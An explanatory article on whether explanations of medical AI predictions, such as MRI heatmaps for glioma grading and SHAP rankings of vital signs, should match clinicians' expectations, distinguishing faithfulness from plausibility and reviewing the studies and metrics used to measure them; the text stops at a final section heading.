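# Should AI explanations match clinicians' expectations? What it means when a medical model relies on different inputs than experts do

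## What clinicians expect an explanation to show

A medical prediction model is a computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate something, such as the grade of a tumour or the chance that the patient will die in hospital. Each piece of information it uses, such as a scan, a pulse rate or a word in an admission note, is called an input. Modern models learn from past cases how inputs relate to outcomes, and what they learn is usually too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Developers therefore often display an explanation beside the prediction, meant to show which inputs the prediction depended on. Clinicians compare the explanation with what they would have looked at, and sometimes the two differ.

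In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) trained a model to classify gliomas, a family of primary brain tumours, as lower-grade or high-grade, a distinction that matters for treatment and prognosis. The model's input is four kinds of MRI image of the same brain. Each kind, called a modality, is made with different scanner settings and brings out different properties of the tissue. The two that matter here are T1C, which shows where tissue has taken up an injected contrast agent, and FLAIR, which reduces the signal from fluid so that abnormal tissue stands out.

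Jin and colleagues showed five neurosurgical residents and one fellow heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the regions important to the prediction, and asked how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. In one remark quoted in the paper, a doctor reports spending 90% of their reading time on the T1C sequence. In another, a doctor says a heatmap picked out the tumour very well on FLAIR but gives it 75 out of 100, because "I would like it to prioritize the T1C" instead. The paper doesn't identify the speakers, so both remarks may come from the same doctor, but both treat T1C as the most important sequence.

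Clinicians' preference for T1C, the contrast-enhanced MRI scan, has medical grounds. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Glioma*, lower-grade gliomas usually do not take up contrast, while glioblastoma, the highest grade, shows a strongly enhancing rim. The review also notes that algorithms may separate the grades better by using features that people do not readily observe. It is therefore sensible for doctors to look at T1C, but this does not mean that a model has to use it too.

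The complaint may reflect a fault in the heatmap. The model may have relied mostly on T1C without the heatmap showing it, and there is some reason to suspect this, since heatmaps from that method tracked the model's own ranking of the four sequences only weakly. If the heatmap was accurate, the complaint is about the model, which relied on FLAIR where a doctor would have used T1C. But the disagreement may instead be over which sequences carry the information needed for grading. FLAIR might be good enough, in which case the doctor took off marks for a departure from reading habits. These possibilities cannot be told apart from a score of 75. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, repeats an older warning that an unreasonable-looking explanation may point to a fault in the model or in the explanation method. The glioma case adds a third possibility,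 that the reader's own expectations are wrong.

### The common forms of explanation

Many explanations start from importance scores, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction or to a model's performance. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over an image. For tabular data such as vital signs and laboratory results, a common display is a ranked list of inputs, and SHAP is a widely used way to compute the scores. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) explain in *Clinicians' Voice* that SHAP starts from the average prediction and adds each input's score, which can be positive or negative, to reach the prediction for a given patient. For example, if the average risk of a complication is 10%, low blood pressure might add 12 percentage points and age another 5, while a normal temperature subtracts 3, giving the patient a predicted risk of 24%.

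A free-text rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, and today a large language model usually writes it.

Heatmaps show which areas of an image mattered to a model's output, but not why. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, ran a larger study with 30 neurosurgeons and found that the coloured areas perplexed doctors whether or not they were the areas the doctors expected. One doctor could not understand why their eyes were being drawn to those spots. Another expected an AI explanation to point out the significant features, put them together and offer a best guess at the diagnosis, as a radiologist does.

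### Faithfulness and plausibility

A model relies on an input when its output depends on that input, whether or not any explanation reports it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports this reliance. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a human expert expects. Jin and colleagues take up this distinction from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software that criticizes many authors for conflating the two. That paper defines plausibility slightly differently, as how convincing an explanation is to humans. The definitions are not equivalent, because a doctor can find an explanation convincing without having expected it.

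An explanation can be plausible without any assurance that it is faithful. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, most of them nurses, about a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. The clinicians saw four forms of explanation. Fifteen preferred free-text rationales to the other forms, and nobody gave the rationales a negative rating for how understandable or reasonable they were. GPT-4 had written these rationales after Hou and Wang gave it the patient's note and the predicted outcome and asked for the top three reasons for and against. This procedure gave GPT-4 no information about how the other model had reached its prediction, so the reasons could be medically sound and still be unrelated to how that model worked. When Hou and Wang sorted the clinicians' comments, they counted an explanation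 as "accurate" if it aligned with the clinicians' expectations and thought processes, so they were using "accurate" to mean plausible.

Participants in the same survey found explanations based on attention weights the least reasonable and the hardest to understand. These explanations highlighted words according to the predicting model's attention weights, internal numbers that govern how much each word influences the processing of the others. Twenty-one participants complained that the highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some highlights fell on words like "of" and "with". Attention weights don't guarantee a faithful explanation, but this was the only one of the four forms that drew directly on the predicting model's internals, and clinicians did not favor it for that.

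Conversely, an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Suppose a model grades a tumour from tissue outside the tumour, and the heatmap correctly colours that tissue. One of the 30 neurosurgeons considered this possibility and said they "would definitely not trust that system", but would be very reassured that the explanation had revealed the problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that such cases arise because human prior knowledge exists independently of the model, so the model's true mechanism need not match it.

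Clinicians can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but they cannot judge whether it is faithful that way because, as Jin and colleagues stress, people do not know what goes on inside the model. Checking faithfulness requires testing the model, for instance by ablation, which means removing or masking an input to see whether the output or the accuracy changes. The trainees in the first glioma study nonetheless tended to assume that the heatmaps were completely faithful, and judged the model's suggestion by how sensible its heatmap looked. With a poor explanation method, this may lead a doctor to reject a correct prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may convince the user that the model follows a rationale it does not.

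### What clinicians ask for

Researchers often hold that explanations should agree with human expectations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes this agreement among its requirements on the grounds that it helps people accept and interpret explanations. In interviews, clinicians mostly say they want it too.

In an early study, *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed 10 clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviewers described a cardiac arrest alarm for a patient the clinician had not thought was at risk, or a high-risk score for a patient who seemed generally well. All ten wanted to know the clinically relevant inputs, in line with evidence-based practice. They expected to have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and wanted to compare the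 model's inputs with their own judgement, especially where the two disagreed.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports 2024 interviews with 14 intensive-care clinicians in Australia, seven doctors and seven nurses. The researchers showed them the cases of two patients whose deterioration an AI alert had correctly predicted. Each alert came with two lists of three contributing factors, each produced by a different explanation method. For the first patient, one list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and the other omitted it. For the second, both lists included the triggering sign but at different ranks. Twelve of the 14 linked trust to how well the tool matched their own thinking, and one doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth". But the differences between the methods worried them little as long as the alert was accurate.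 One senior nurse would take an alert seriously and examine the patient "even if the explanation's not that great".

The researchers found that tolerance using cases in which the prediction was right. A clinician who receives a live alert on a ward does not yet know whether the prediction is right, and the explanation is one of the few ways to check it. The finding is also limited to differences between two explanations. When an explanation differed from the clinician's own reasoning, Rahman's team found that large discrepancies could cause scepticism.

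Clinicians can also distrust an explanation because it seems too simple. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians from several specialties in the Netherlands and used a toy example to show them importance scores, rules, and counterfactuals (the smallest change to a patient's data that would alter the prediction). The clinicians tended to prefer importance scores, which they could take in at a glance. But one asked whether it was really that simple, and another found such a display almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Röber and colleagues also worry, though their interviews did not test this, that a simple explanation that matches the user's expectations may reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence because it fits what one already believes.

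Clinicians want an explanation to fit what they know, but they also want to learn something from it. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and found that the clinicians valued novel, context-sensitive insights, whereas developers prioritised performance figures. A nurse in the Australian study gave the example of length of stay. Staff already know that patients who stay longer run a higher risk of hospital-acquired complications, so an explanation that names length of stay is plausible but adds little. When Jin and colleagues asked their six trainees when they would check a heatmap, five chose verifying the AI's decisions, two chose learning from the AI and one chose making a new medical discovery.

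These wishes conflict, because if every explanation matched what the clinician had in mind, none could draw attention to an input the clinician had overlooked. An explanation that includes an unexpected input might point to something the clinician missed, or it might be wrong, and the clinician can't tell which from how the explanation looks.

Part of the conflict disappears because an explanation can use familiar inputs to support a conclusion the clinician did not expect. In the Toronto scenarios, the alarm surprised the clinicians, and they wanted recognisable reasons for it. A senior doctor in the Australian study likewise said that a plausible explanation would oblige them to rethink, which only makes sense if "plausible" means credible on inspection rather than expected beforehand. A nurse who had not thought of sepsis may understand the alert at once if it lists a rising heart rate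 and a falling blood pressure.

Unfamiliar inputs are a harder case, and the interviews give less guidance on them. Mingels and Penders' finding about novelty concerns the value of a whole decision-support system, and does not show that clinicians would welcome unfamiliar inputs in an explanation. The larger neurosurgical study, by Jin and colleagues, is more relevant. From interviews with five doctors and written comments from seven, they concluded that an explanation should show which MRI sequence mattered most to the model, even if physicians would rank the sequences differently. But the features marked within each sequence should not depart too far from clinical knowledge. On T1C versus FLAIR, their view was therefore more lenient than that of the doctor who gave 75 out of 100.

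The interviews show what some clinicians want from an explanation, but the samples are too small to show how common each wish is. The interviews also record what clinicians say they do or want, so experiments on their decisions are needed to find out what they actually do.

### Three comparisons behind one complaint

"This explanation looks wrong" can express the result of three different comparisons.

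The explanation may not be faithful to the model, and checking this requires testing the model. For the glioma model, a tester could mask T1C and FLAIR separately and compare how much accuracy drops.

A model may not rely on the inputs that experts prioritise. Expert priorities are the inputs that clinicians say, or show by their behaviour, matter most for a task. For example, a clinician who spends 90% of their reading time on T1C shows that T1C is a priority. Clinicians can observe only a divergence, meaning a difference between these priorities and the inputs that an explanation reports as important. They can learn about the model from a divergence only to the extent that the explanation is faithful.

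The expert may also be wrong about the patient's condition. Doctors' reading habits are evidence of how they grade gliomas. Whether those habits lead to the right grade depends on what a pathologist finds in the tumour tissue, which a heatmap can't show.

A doctor can only compare the explanation with their own expectations. A mismatch could come from the model, the explanation or the expectations. Agreement can also mislead, because two errors may cancel out. If the model relies on FLAIR when it should not, but a poor heatmap highlights T1C, a doctor who wanted the model to prioritize T1C will be satisfied.

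## How agreement between explanations and experts is measured

To measure how closely an explanation matches an expert's expectations, a researcher needs a record of those expectations and a rule for comparing the explanation with them. The record may be an outline around a tumour, a ranked list of vital signs, a written reason, a mark out of 100 or a diagnostic rule. Each kind of record captures only part of what the expert had in mind, so the same explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

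Such scores all measure plausibility, but their names vary. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, call the property "coherence". *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* calls it "alignment", and *Unifying VXAI* also includes "localization" scores, which compare a heatmap with a marked region.

Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of these offered only examples that looked reasonable, which is an informal appeal to plausibility. Another 58%, about 181 papers, included at least one quantitative test. Plausibility was one of the two properties these papers tested most, and 73 of them tested only one property, often plausibility. The review lists about 60 papers that compare explanations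 with an answer drawn from domain knowledge, about twice as many as it lists for the most common test of faithfulness, in which researchers remove inputs one by one in order of importance and observe how the output changes.

Few of these tests involved experts directly. Only 22% of the 312 papers included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited people from the relevant profession. Expert involvement was not much more common in medical imaging, where Jin and colleagues reviewed 102 papers that applied or proposed explanation methods. Of those papers, 35% used computed scores alone, 8% asked physicians, and 5% did both.

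### Overlap with an outline

The most common score for heatmaps is intersection over union. The researcher picks a cut-off and treats the pixels above it as the highlighted region. The score is the area shared by this region and the expert's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. If a radiologist's outline covers 100 pixels, the highlighted region covers 150, and 50 pixels lie in both, then the two cover 200 pixels in total and the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

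The share of heat inside the outline is the sum of the importance scores there divided by the total for the whole image, so it needs no cut-off. If the total is 200 and the scores inside the outline add up to 140, the share is 0.7.

These two measures can disagree sharply. If the only heat is a 10-pixel spot in the middle of the 100-pixel tumour, the share is 1.0 but the intersection over union is only 0.10. Which number is fairer depends on whether the expert wanted the heatmap to point to the tumour or to cover it. The pointing game, another measure in Nauta and colleagues' catalogue, is even more lenient, because a heatmap passes if a single point, usually the hottest, is inside the marked region.

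All three assume that the outline shows what the expert considers important, which it may not. An outline records where the abnormality is. In the glioma data that Jin and colleagues used, all four MRI sequences shared one tumour outline, so it could not show whether an expert preferred T1C to FLAIR. An outline also leaves out the surrounding tissue that a radiologist may look at for context. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Explainability* that eye-tracking could recover some of that information.

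### Ranked lists and written reasons

For tabular data, the researcher compares two lists of inputs. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used two measures for this. Feature agreement is the fraction of inputs that appear in the top *n* of both lists. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With no ties, it is

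$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between an input's positions in the two lists and *n* is now the total number of inputs.

Suppose a clinician ranks five vital signs in the order oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, and the explanation ranks them in the order respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, temperature, heart rate. Four inputs differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Feature agreement is 0 for the top input alone and 1 for the top two.

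The choice of *n* can therefore decide the result, and it does so in real data too. Brankovic and colleagues compared several explanation methods on models that predicted deterioration in hospital patients. The methods agreed with one another on the top input 84% of the time, on the top two 20% of the time, and on the top three less than 3% of the time. The team also considered scoring whether inputs held the same position, but their clinical collaborator advised against it. Vital signs depend on one another, so differences in the order of the top few carry little information.

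Brankovic and colleagues also compared explanations with recorded alerts instead of expert opinion. The record system at one Australian hospital logged which measurement set off each "red flag" alert. For every alert that the model had correctly predicted up to eight hours ahead, they checked whether the top input in the explanation was the measurement that later triggered it. They ran the comparison with and without cases whose top input was administrative, such as length of stay, because no such input could match a trigger. Those cases made up 2.7% of all cases for one combination of model and explanation method and 37% for another.

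This standard does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For example, a model might correctly predict a fall in oxygen saturation from a rising respiratory rate. An accurate explanation would then name respiratory rate and would count as a mismatch.

Researchers often score written explanations by how many words and phrases they share with a reference text, using BLEU and ROUGE, measures that come from machine translation and automatic summarisation. A correct explanation can score lower because it is worded differently from the reference. When no expert reference exists, some researchers use the output of an established explanation method instead, so the score measures agreement between two algorithms.

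Clinicians can rate heatmaps directly, without a reference to compare them with. A doctor can consider location, sequence and anything else that seems relevant. But a single rating does not show what the doctor based it on, and rating each new heatmap takes more of the doctor's time.

### Weighting each MRI sequence

Jin and colleagues wanted a computed score that would reflect how doctors prioritise some MRI sequences over others. Their score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), combines the share of heatmap intensity inside the tumour on each sequence with a weight for that sequence.

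The weight is a Shapley value, which comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the MRI sequences and the payoff is the model's accuracy:

$$\varphi_m = \sum_{c \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|c|!\,(M-|c|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(c\cup\{m\})-v(c)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sequences, $M is the number of sequences, and $c$ is any group of sequences that excludes $m$. The value $v(c)$ is the model's accuracy when the sequences outside $c$ are replaced with zeros. The term in square brackets is the accuracy gained by adding $m$ to $c$. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average gain from adding $m$ across every order in which the sequences could be added.

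Suppose, as an invented example with two sequences, that the model is right 50% of the time with neither, 84% with T1C alone, 60% with FLAIR alone and 90% with both. T1C adds 34 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes after FLAIR, an average of 32. FLAIR adds 10 points when it comes first and 6 when it comes after T1C, an average of 8. The two averages add up to the full 40-point gain, and dividing each by 40 gives weights of 0.8 for T1C and 0.2 for FLAIR.

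MSFI is then the weighted average of the shares of heat:

$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, s_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}, \qquad s_m = \frac{\text{heat inside the outline on sequence } m}{\text{all heat on sequence } m}$$

If T1C has a weight of 0.8 and FLAIR has a weight of 0.2, a heatmap with 0.3 of its T1C heat and 0.9 of its FLAIR heat inside the tumour scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. A heatmap with these shares reversed scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. An unweighted average would be 0.6 for both. The second heatmap scores higher because more of its heat is inside the tumour on T1C, the sequence that contributes more to the model's accuracy.

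MSFI weights each MRI sequence by how much the model relies on it, not by how important clinicians consider it. Suppose another model depends mostly on FLAIR, with weights of 0.2 for T1C and 0.8 for FLAIR. The first heatmap, which locates the tumour poorly on T1C and well on FLAIR, now scores 0.78. A neurosurgeon who spends 90% of the reading time on T1C may well object to that model, but MSFI does not measure whether the model shares the doctor's priorities.

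MSFI also captures little of how a heatmap divides its heat among the sequences. Each share is a fraction of the heat on its own sequence, so a heatmap with a faint but well-placed patch on T1C and intense colour all over FLAIR gets full credit for T1C. The doctor who took off marks because the heatmap did not prioritise T1C was objecting to something the formula leaves out. Jin and colleagues measured that separately by ranking the sequences by their total heat and comparing this ranking with the ranking by Shapley value, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. That comparison doesn't involve clinicians' expectations, so it tests faithfulness.

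### The glioma experiment

Jin and colleagues applied these measures to 16 methods of making a heatmap. Nine mainly use gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. Six change or remove parts of the input and record the effect. One, GradCAM, uses the activity of an internal layer of the network.

The real scans came from BraTS 2020, a public collection of brain tumour MRI. The grading model, a three-dimensional neural network, averaged 87.8% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set. For these scans, the researchers calculated the MSFI weights by blanking out only the tumour region on each sequence instead of the whole sequence.

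Nobody knows exactly which features a model uses on real scans, so the researchers also built synthetic scans. They generated round tumours to stand for lower-grade gliomas and irregular ones for high-grade. The shape on T1C always matched the correct label, while the shape on FLAIR matched it only 70% of the time. A second network reached 95.7% accuracy on these images. To test which sequence it used, the researchers gave it tumours whose shapes on T1C and FLAIR pointed to opposite grades. The network's answer followed T1C 99% of the time and never followed FLAIR. Because the researchers knew which feature the network depended on and where it was, MSFI measures faithfulness on these images.

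The six neurosurgical trainees rated heatmaps in a one-hour online survey. The researchers randomly chose one scan that the model had graded correctly and one that it had graded incorrectly. The table shows six of the 16 methods, and every column has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Doctors' rating | MSFI, real scans | MSFI, synthetic scans | Match with the model's ranking of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
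| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| DeepLift | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| InputXGradient | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| GradCAM | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | not computable |

On the real scans, average MSFI ranged from 0.04 to 0.54, and scores for the same method varied widely between patients. DeepLift had the highest average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. On the synthetic scans, no method reached 0.5, so even the best heatmaps put much of their heat outside the feature the network was using. Most methods did better at ranking whole sequences, but GradCAM and two others could not be scored on this because they produce one heatmap for all four sequences.

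Doctors did not give the most faithful methods the highest ratings. They rated SmoothGrad highest, but it had one of the lowest faithfulness scores on the synthetic scans. InputXGradient best matched the model's ranking of sequences, but doctors gave it a rating of 0.1. These ratings come from six people looking at very few scans, so the order of the methods could easily change in a larger study.

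Jin and colleagues also checked whether a plausible heatmap indicates a correct prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, MSFI differed significantly between correctly and incorrectly graded scans. But the two groups' scores overlapped too much for a doctor to tell from the plausibility of a single heatmap whether the prediction was right.

MSFI was meant to substitute for a doctor's assessment, and its correlation with doctors' ratings was 0.43. The unweighted share of heatmap intensity inside the tumour had the same correlation with the ratings, and intersection over union had a correlation of 0.26. MSFI and the unweighted share had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, so weighting the sequences made no visible difference to how well the score predicted doctors' ratings.

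The doctors barely agreed with one another, so no score could have tracked these ratings closely. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The heatmap that one doctor marked at 75 out of 100 came from Feature Ablation, which averaged only 0.4, with a standard deviation just as large.

### Plausibility on a 2025 scorecard

The glioma results date from 2022, and all 16 methods are from 2019 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about later techniques. Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested two methods from 2020 to demonstrate a broader framework for assessing explanations in medical devices.

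The framework has four criteria. Consistency is whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. Plausibility is how closely the explanation agrees with an expert reference, measured by overlap or rank correlation. Fidelity is the framework's term for faithfulness, and usefulness is whether the explanation helps clinicians do the task. Developers would report the results on a scorecard, along with the method's intended use and known failures.

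The demonstration used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a single lesion. The team had trained the detection model on lesions with a 7 mm radius and tested it on lesions with a 5 mm radius, so that it would make some mistakes. They measured plausibility as the intersection over union between the heatmap's hottest area and the lesion's known position. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what they contribute, scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity.

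In that comparison, the more plausible method was also more faithful, unlike SmoothGrad in the glioma study. But the comparison covered only two methods and one artificial task, and the position of a synthetic lesion is a fact about the image, not a clinician's expectation.

Lago and colleagues set no threshold for any criterion, leaving developers to justify their own for each application. They recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and running a study with clinicians only for explanations that pass all three. A developer who follows this order might discard an implausible explanation before finding out whether it is faithful, although the paper itself describes a heatmap that has low plausibility because it correctly exposes a flawed model.

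### Testing predictions against critical symptoms

Overlap scores and ratings compare an expert's expectations with an explanation, but the explanation may be wrong about the model. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) instead compares a diagnostic rule with the model itself. It uses abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of input values that guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Because the guarantee is logical rather than estimated, such an explanation can't be wrong about which values are sufficient.

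Sonna and Grastien compare a model's explanations with a critical property, a combination of findings that a clinician would accept as enough for a positive diagnosis. For each patient who has these findings, they first check whether the model gives a positive diagnosis. If it doesn't, they count the case as a misclassification. Otherwise, they look for an abductive explanation (a set of inputs sufficient for the model's answer) that leaves out the critical findings. If one exists, they count the case as misaligned.

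Suppose clinicians regard crushing chest pain together with a certain ECG change as enough to diagnose a heart attack. A patient has both, is over 60 and has diabetes. One model gives a positive diagnosis only when both findings are present. That pair is its only abductive explanation, so the model is aligned. A second model uses the same rule but also gives a positive diagnosis to anyone over 60 with diabetes. For this patient, age and diabetes alone guarantee a positive diagnosis, so the case counts as misaligned even though the diagnosis is correct.

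That standard is strict. Sonna and Grastien also propose a looser one, which requires only one abductive explanation that contains the critical findings. The second model would meet this looser standard.

The strict test was tried on two well-known public datasets, using three simple models and reducing every input to yes or no. No model misclassified a critical case. On the breast tumour data, even the best model was aligned in only about 14% of critical cases. On the heart disease data, the best model was misaligned in fewer than 6% of cases and the worst in about 14%.

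These percentages do not measure the models' agreement with clinicians, because no clinician supplied the critical properties. Sonna and Grastien extracted them from the training data by searching for combinations that never occurred in a patient with a negative label. They acknowledge that rules found this way need careful clinical validation. The breast tumour rule seems especially doubtful because it treats *few* concave points on the cell nuclei, together with low texture, as sufficient for cancer, whereas irregular nuclei are usually the worrying ones. Sonna and Grastien also report 357 positive cases among 569 tumours, but 357 is the number of benign tumours in that dataset, so the labels may be reversed.

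The method does not depend on those rules. Given the critical findings from a clinical guideline, it could show whether a small model can reach a diagnosis without relying on them. It is less useful when no short list of findings settles the diagnosis, and it is hard to apply to heatmaps because a single pixel is not a symptom.

### Whose expectations count

Every measure so far assumes a single expert view, but the six trainees in the glioma study did not share one. There is larger evidence of disagreement from a different task, in which physicians judged whether chatbots' answers to health questions in the HealthBench evaluation dataset met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

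Unusually strict or lenient graders explained little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was chance. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed.

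Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a separate group of physicians had marked the question as lacking context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical, meaning that more context would not have resolved it. However, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

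These percentages come from grading chatbot answers, so they don't transfer to judging heatmaps. But the finding about missing context suggests splitting up the single question in the glioma survey, which didn't specify whether to rate the location, the choice of sequence or the extent of the colour. Separate questions might bring the ratings closer together. If the HealthBench result applies here, they would not remove the disagreement, because most of it remained after Borgohain and Mariathas had accounted for everything they could measure.

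Some of the disagreement may come from individual doctors being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For slides showing atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the dataset can't show how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

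An agreement score therefore needs to be compared with how well experts agree with each other. If two radiologists' outlines of the same lesion have an intersection over union of 0.6, a heatmap that scores 0.6 against one outline matches it as well as the other radiologist's outline does. Without the second outline, 0.6 would look like a failure. On HealthBench, agreement between a model grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians.

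Combining the experts into one reference hides their disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full spread of physicians' labels, so that an evaluator can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that matches a minority view. The same could apply to explanations. If four of six neurosurgeons expect T1C to dominate and two are satisfied with FLAIR, scoring the heatmap against each of them preserves the split, while averaging the scores would make it look as if all six found the heatmap mediocre. This requires several experts per case, which is expensive. Even in HealthBench, 94% of cases had just two graders, so most disagreements were one against one, with no majority.

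## Should agreement with experts be a requirement for explanation methods?

Agreement with experts becomes a requirement when a developer uses a plausibility score to choose between explanation methods, or a reviewer rejects a method that scores too low. In one study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% picked an explanation method for its plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023; XAI means explainable AI) cites this study and argues against evaluating or optimising explanation methods for plausibility if the methods may reach users in critical tasks.

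Others consider plausibility essential. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, calls it the most fundamental property of a valid explanation and a necessary condition for every purpose of explainable AI. People who want to require it usually argue that plausible explanations are easier to understand, show that the model has learned medicine, earn trust, and let clinicians check a prediction.

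Jin and colleagues assume the explanations are already reasonably faithful when they examine such claims. This makes their task harder, because unfaithful explanations are easy to criticize. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* had already called it dangerous to conflate faithfulness with plausibility.

### Ease of understanding

According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and it must be plausible to be intelligible because plausibility matters to how people make sense of things.

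Doctors' preferences fit this claim. In *The XAI alignment problem*, an earlier version of their critique, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) report that neurosurgeons preferred heatmaps that left out some expected regions to heatmaps that added unexpected ones. A heatmap supplies only a region and a prediction, so the doctor has to work out the reasoning that connects them. For example, the doctor might reason that the region shows contrast enhancement, which indicates a high-grade tumour. When the heatmap highlights tissue outside the tumour, the doctor has no knowledge that would connect it to the prediction, even if the model has found a real association there.

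Jin and colleagues reply that the doctor is missing information, which a developer can supply without changing the highlighted region. They illustrate this with a model that tells bees from flies. One heatmap scores 0.4 for plausibility because it overlaps only partly with the features a person would use, and a viewer can't tell whether it highlights the insect's legs or the flower. Another scores 0.9 and clearly highlights the legs. A third explanation also scores 0.4 but adds the words "legs, flower", so the viewer can tell that the model relied partly on the flower, which is a bad reason for calling an insect a bee. They compare the model to an alien that should speak a human language but need not use a human's exact words.

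This argument works against overlap scores, but less well against the broader idea of plausibility. Jin and colleagues concede that when people judge plausibility themselves, a fuller explanation can seem more plausible even if it names inputs they would not have chosen. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* defines plausibility differently, as alignment with the user's understanding of how the model works. On that definition, a doctor who knows that a model relies on FLAIR would find a FLAIR heatmap plausible, even if the doctor would have used T1C. Someone who uses either of these senses can accept the bee example and still require plausibility, but can no longer measure it by overlap with an outline of the tumour.

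When text is added to a heatmap, someone also has to show that the text describes what the model used. Jin and colleagues leave open how to test the faithfulness of the combined explanation.

### Evidence that the model learned medicine

A heatmap that highlights the tumour suggests that a tumour-grading model has learned something relevant to grading, but only if the heatmap is faithful to the model. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post on medical AI, adds that an explanation describes the model, not the world. A clinician can learn about disease from it only to the extent that the model has learned something true about disease, and even a very accurate model may not have learned much.

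Jin and colleagues object that a plausibility score mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the explanation method. They compare an explanation method to a telescope. What an astronomer sees depends on both the lens and the sky, and a better lens does not change the sky. Similarly, the model learns the features, and the explanation method is meant to show them.

For example, they applied twelve heatmap methods to brain tumour models with an average accuracy of 0.89 and to knee lesion models with an average accuracy of 0.70. The same methods produced significantly more plausible heatmaps on the brain task. The methods' plausibility rankings were also only moderately similar across the two tasks, so a developer can't assume that the most plausible method on one task will be the most plausible on another.

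Agreement with experts can be evidence about a model when the explanation method stays the same. If a faithful method shows one model relying on the tumour and another relying on a label in the corner of the scan, the difference comes from the models. Jin and colleagues accept that developers can use plausibility to train a better model, which is a different task from choosing a better explanation method. A hospital comparing explanation methods for a model it has already bought can't use agreement scores this way, because the model doesn't change.

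Jin and colleagues also argue that plausibility and faithfulness are conditionally independent. Once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility depends on the expert's expectations and its faithfulness depends on the model, so neither score can be inferred from the other. The two can still be related across different explanations. If a model relies on the tumour, the more faithful of two heatmaps will often also be the more plausible. But to use plausibility as a rough guide to faithfulness, a developer would first have to know that the model relies on the tumour, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

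### Choosing the most plausible method

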